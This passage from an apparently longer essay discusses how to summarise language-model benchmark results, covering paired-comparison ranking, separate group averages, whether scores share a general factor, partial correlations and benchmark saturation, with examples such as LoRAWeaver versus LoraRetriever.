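Paired comparison can also rank more than two systems. The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a strength and sets the probability that system A beats system B on a question or task to

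P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

where a and b are their strengths. With only two systems, the best fit is simply each one's share of the wins. LoRAWeaver wins 53% of the untied tasks on the 7B model and 59% on the 13B model. Even the larger share is weak evidence, since 46 tosses of a fair coin would give a split as uneven as 27 to 19 about 30% of the time.

The model also gives each system a single strength across all kinds of task. This is a poor assumption when one router is better at closed-book questions and another at struct-to-text. The same concern applies to any single ranking, unless scores in different families largely reflect one general ability.

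### Separate scores for separate groups

A researcher can also report several averages instead of one. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, partly to test Canon layers, a small addition that mixes information between neighbouring tokens. Allen-Zhu reported separate averages for 13 knowledge and commonsense benchmarks, 12 measures from a collection that includes SQuAD and TriviaQA, and 20 measures from BabiLong, a test with long inputs.

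Canon layers raised the 8-billion-parameter Transformer's three averages by 0.8, 0.1 and 4.0 points. A plain mean of the three groups would give a gain of 1.6 points and hide that most of the improvement came on BabiLong.

The study also tested linear models, which need less compute than Transformers. They matched or beat Transformers on the 13 benchmarks, but in a separate retrieval test that Allen-Zhu added, they often failed to find a person's year of birth in a few short statements mixed with 500 unrelated tokens. Reweighting the 13 benchmarks would not have revealed this weakness, because they largely test knowledge stored in a model's weights.

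Separate reporting has drawbacks too. Researchers choose the groups, each group score is still an average, and more scores make a false positive more likely. In the summary tables, Allen-Zhu also gives each model its best score over two or three learning rates on each task, which tends to favour lucky results. The same study avoids this in a stricter comparison. On the 13 benchmarks, the worst Transformer with Canon layers beat the best one without them at every size and training length tested.

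In the LoRAWeaver table, six of the ten families change winner between the 7B and 13B models. Of the four that don't, coreference and sentiment analysis have gaps of at most three points. LoRAWeaver leads in closed-book question answering by 16.5 points on the 7B model and 12.5 on the 13B, and LoraRetriever leads in struct-to-text by 7.6 and 9.3. Someone choosing between the routers would learn more from those last two families than from either macro average.

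## Do scores in different families rise together across models?

The choice of average matters when comparing LoRAWeaver and LoraRetriever because they are strong in different families. If one system led in every family, any sensible average would put it first. The best defence of averaging is that language models' scores mostly rise together across families. For example, a model that does well at reading comprehension usually does well at inference and commonsense too, so a single average ranks models with little loss of information.

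In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests correlate positively, and he proposed a single general ability to explain it (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). If language models have a similar general ability, each test score is a noisy measure of it, and averaging many scores reduces the noise.

The strength of this defence depends on the correlation r between tests. Suppose two researchers each average K tests, with no test in common, and every pair of tests correlates at r. Their two averages then correlate at

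R = Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r)

If the two researchers use five tests each and r = 0.7, R is 0.92, so they would rank models almost identically. If r = 0.2, R is only 0.56, and their rankings would depend heavily on which tests they chose.

### Removing general ability: an invented example

Here are invented scores for five models. The "general level" is each model's average on a large set of other tasks.

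| Model | General level | Reading comprehension | Inference | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 44 | 39 | 37 |
| B | 50 | 48 | 50 | 56 |
| C | 60 | 56 | 66 | 60 |
| D | 70 | 68 | 62 | 64 |
| E | 80 | 84 | 83 | 83 |

Scores on reading comprehension, paraphrase and inference correlate with one another at 0.92 to 0.96 across the models. The average of the three ranks the models from A (lowest) to E (highest), and reading comprehension and paraphrase give the same order. The only exception is inference, where C scores four points higher than D.

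These high correlations arise mainly because E is good at everything and A is bad at everything. A partial correlation removes that effect. For tasks a and b and general level g, it is

r(a, b | g) = (r_ab − r_ag · r_bg) / √((1 − r_ag²)(1 − r_bg²))

The partial correlation measures whether models that score above their own general level on one task also tend to do so on the other. It is zero between reading comprehension and each of the other two tasks. It is 0.60 between inference and paraphrase, largely because model D falls well below its general level on both. The raw correlations barely show this difference.

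Factor analysis looks at all the tasks at once. It models the scores x of each language model as

x = Lf + e

where f holds a few hidden abilities, L holds the loadings (how strongly each task depends on each ability) and e is whatever is specific to a task. If one factor accounts for most of the shared variation and every task loads on it, a single number is a reasonable summary. Principal component analysis is a simpler relative that looks for the weighted sum of scores with the most variation.

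### What text models show

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests. Across models, the mean correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.56. The researchers found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text).

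Tasks from several FLAN families load on the comprehension factor: BoolQ at 0.72, HellaSwag at 0.88, the summarisation set XSum at 0.91 and the film reviews in IMDB at 0.84. School maths problems load on the reasoning factor instead. BoolQ correlates at 0.92 with a version of Natural Questions that supplies the passage, while IMDB and the maths problems correlate at only 0.12. The 27 tasks include no inference or paraphrase datasets, so we can't tell from this study which factors those two families would load on.

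The factors are uncertain because there were almost as many tasks as models. The fit was poor by the usual standards, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge, though a second statistical method produced much the same groups. They also found that instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning (correlation 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). Averaging over all the tasks would partly hide both effects.

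Later studies mostly found a stronger common factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes Ilić and Gignac's analysis of 591 models from a public leaderboard. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard of recent models and counted each reasoning setting of a model separately. The shares in the last column come from different methods, so only their rough sizes can be compared.

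| Study | Models | Tests | Mean correlation | Share of variation in the largest factor or component (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 33 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 0.82 | 90 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 79 |

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. It gives 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, although its notes on method swap these two figures.

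The formula above implies that correlations this high make a broad average very stable. But some of the correlation arises because large new models beat small old ones at nearly everything. Across 19 BIG-Bench Hard subtasks, Kearns found a mean rank correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after subtracting the scores predicted from model size. When Krakauer removed the trend with release date, the mean correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor.

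Epoch AI warns that the range of models matters when interpreting these correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two the same way. A high correlation across such a wide range is much less useful for choosing between models released in the same month.

Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. Zhu's main test kept one factor, while a similar test on Kearns's subtasks suggested five. By Zhu's account, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Zhu points out that the number depends as much on the rule for keeping factors as on the data.

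Partial correlations can also be misleading. When Krakauer removed the first component from five benchmarks, the ten remaining correlations had a mean of −0.24, and seven were negative. This is mostly a result of arithmetic rather than trade-offs between skills. The first component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so after its removal each model's remaining scores add up to about zero. If five quantities always add up to zero and vary by similar amounts, their mean correlation is −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. The informative results are the two pairs far above that level. Competition maths and graduate-level science questions correlate at +0.59, and school maths and programming at +0.53, though both figures are rough because there are only 19 models.

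As a more practical test, Zhu predicted models' scores on one benchmark from their scores on the other eleven. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work, the mean of the other scores explained 77% of the variation between models, and using three factors instead raised this to 81%. This small gain was statistically clear with the best-fitting prediction methods, but it reversed with methods based on decision trees. One index therefore explains most of the differences between these models, but Zhu still recommends reporting the benchmarks separately.

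### Forty-five models on document tasks

Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models*, compared pairs of tasks within and across families, the same comparison that would test FLAN's families. They tested 45 models that accept both images and text and have 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. Each model performed 13 tasks on pages from real documents in five languages. The researchers grouped the tasks into seven families: transcription, layout, information extraction, classification, question answering, summarisation and translation.

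Across the 45 models, the mean correlation between tasks was 0.66. Gabburo and colleagues then controlled for general ability, measured for each pair of tasks as a model's mean score on the remaining tasks, and the mean partial correlation fell to 0.09. They conclude that task performances are largely independent after this adjustment.

That conclusion is right, but it doesn't count against a general ability. Suppose every pair of the 13 tasks correlated at exactly 0.66 because of one shared ability and nothing else. The mean of the other eleven tasks would correlate with each task at 0.79, and the formula for partial correlation would give

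(0.66 − 0.79²) / (1 − 0.79²) ≈ 0.08

A single ability therefore predicts almost the same drop. On the same assumption, the mean of the other eleven tasks explains about 63% of the variation in a task's scores. The other 37%, which a general score leaves out, is specific to that task or is noise.

Some of the remaining correlation follows task families. Of the 78 pairs among the 13 tasks, the seven within a family had a mean partial correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.07 for the 71 across families. When Gabburo and colleagues shuffled the family labels 20,000 times, a difference that large appeared in under 1% of the shuffles (p = 0.009). The evidence is a little weaker than this suggests, because the pairs share tasks and so are not independent, and three of the seven come from question answering.

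Models with similar average scores can have different strengths. Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion parameters, averages 66.3, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 averages 65.4. Yet Qwen3-VL leads by 13 points on questions about tables, and Gemma 4 leads by 14 on locating the parts of a page. The most extreme case is dots.ocr, a small model built for transcription, which scores 75.6 on extracting text and 0.3 on extracting names. It fails partly because it doesn't follow instructions and answers every prompt in its own page-layout format.

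The method and the reason for caution about one number apply to text families too, but the figures of 0.38 and 0.07 do not. Transcription and page layout have no counterpart among FLAN's families, and the document tasks include no inference or paraphrase detection. The 45 models include three transcription specialists, which probably lower the correlations. Another Qwen model wrote most of the reference answers. Qwen models scored 7.8 points higher than other models of the same size, and their advantage was larger on tasks scored by similarity to those answers, so a shared writing style may explain some of the correlation between tasks.

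Averaging is also hardest to defend for the comparisons that FLAN's successors usually make. LoRAWeaver and LoraRetriever were tested on the same Llama 2 models, and Longpre and colleagues tuned the same T5 on different mixtures. Using one base model holds general ability roughly constant, so the systems differ mostly in ways that a general factor doesn't capture. I would trust a macro average to compare a 2022 model with a 2026 one, but not to choose between two ways of adapting the same model.

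### Correlated scores are not evidence of transfer

A correlation between scores in different families across finished models does not show that training a model on one family improves its performance on another. Testing for that effect requires an experiment that changes the training data.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. For example, if every new model were trained on better inference data and, separately, better paraphrase data, scores on the two tasks would correlate almost perfectly even if neither kind of data helped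 with the other task.

Transfer can also occur without showing up in the correlation between scores. If every developer used the same inference data and it raised every model's paraphrase score by ten points, the correlation would not reveal the transfer, because all the models would have gained equally.

Epoch AI finds slight evidence that how scores rise together depends on what developers choose to focus on. The first principal component accounts for about half of the variation in its benchmark scores. A much weaker second component, of borderline statistical significance, mostly separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Models that score high on the second component do well at tasks that involve operating software and worse on vision and very hard maths, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

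Shared pretraining may also explain why scores are correlated. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks while nine models were learning from text. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with a mean rank correlation of 0.81. They learned copying first, then simple facts and coreference, then logic, and then arithmetic with several steps. If models learn skills in much the same order, a model that is further along will be better at most tasks. This doesn't show that practising one skill teaches another.

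Even when scores in two task families rise together across models, training on both families together can lower the score in one. Burnell and colleagues found summarisation and commonsense datasets on the same factor, yet when Aribandi and colleagues trained the two families together, the commonsense score fell by 6.3 points. The studies used different datasets, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but nobody could have predicted the loss from the shared factor.

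### Classic datasets near their ceiling

A dataset helps to rank models only while their scores differ. Krakauer measures this spread by the standard deviation of scores among models released at about the same time, and treats a benchmark as losing its power to separate models when scores exceed 90%. Old datasets also drop out of use, and Krakauer's table has no scores for the latest models on HellaSwag, ARC or Winogrande. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks and, as Zhu reports, found that nearly half were saturated and that older ones were more likely to be.

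Several of FLAN's test sets reached that region years ago:

| Dataset | Family | Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | sentiment | FLAN, 2021, family held out | 97.8 |
| StoryCloze | commonsense | T0, 2021, family held out | 94.7 |
| RTE | inference | T5, trained on RTE | 92.5 |
| BoolQ, ARC and AI2 science, averaged | question answering | Flan-PaLM 540B, 2022, trained on them | 89.9 |

None of the studies in this section gives a score for a leading 2025 or 2026 model on BoolQ, RTE, ANLI or a paraphrase dataset. The leaderboard that Zhu used covers academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents, instruction following and professional work. Judging from older scores, today's best models probably score too close together on BoolQ and RTE for either dataset to rank them reliably. It is harder to tell whether the same is true of ANLI, because FLAN got less than half of its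 first round right. It is also harder to tell for the paraphrase datasets, because their published scores come mostly from small or old models.

The same datasets can still distinguish between small models. In 2025, Krishna and colleagues found that an untuned Llama 3.2 did no better than guessing on MNLI and PAWS. Whether scores on a classic dataset have reached their ceiling therefore depends on which models a researcher compares.

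Ceilings also distort correlations. If every model scores between 96% and 98% on a dataset, most of the remaining differences come from mislabelled examples and chance. The dataset's correlation with others then drops towards zero, which could make it look like a test of a separate ability in a factor analysis. Krakauer found that the first component's share of the variation fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among later ones, and attributes this to specialisation. But the later group has only four models, and saturation may account for part of the fall, since some of the benchmarks were close to their ceilings by then.

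Saturated families also shrink the differences between models in a macro average. If two models tie at the ceiling in four of ten families and one leads by ten points in each of the other six, its lead in the macro average is only six points.
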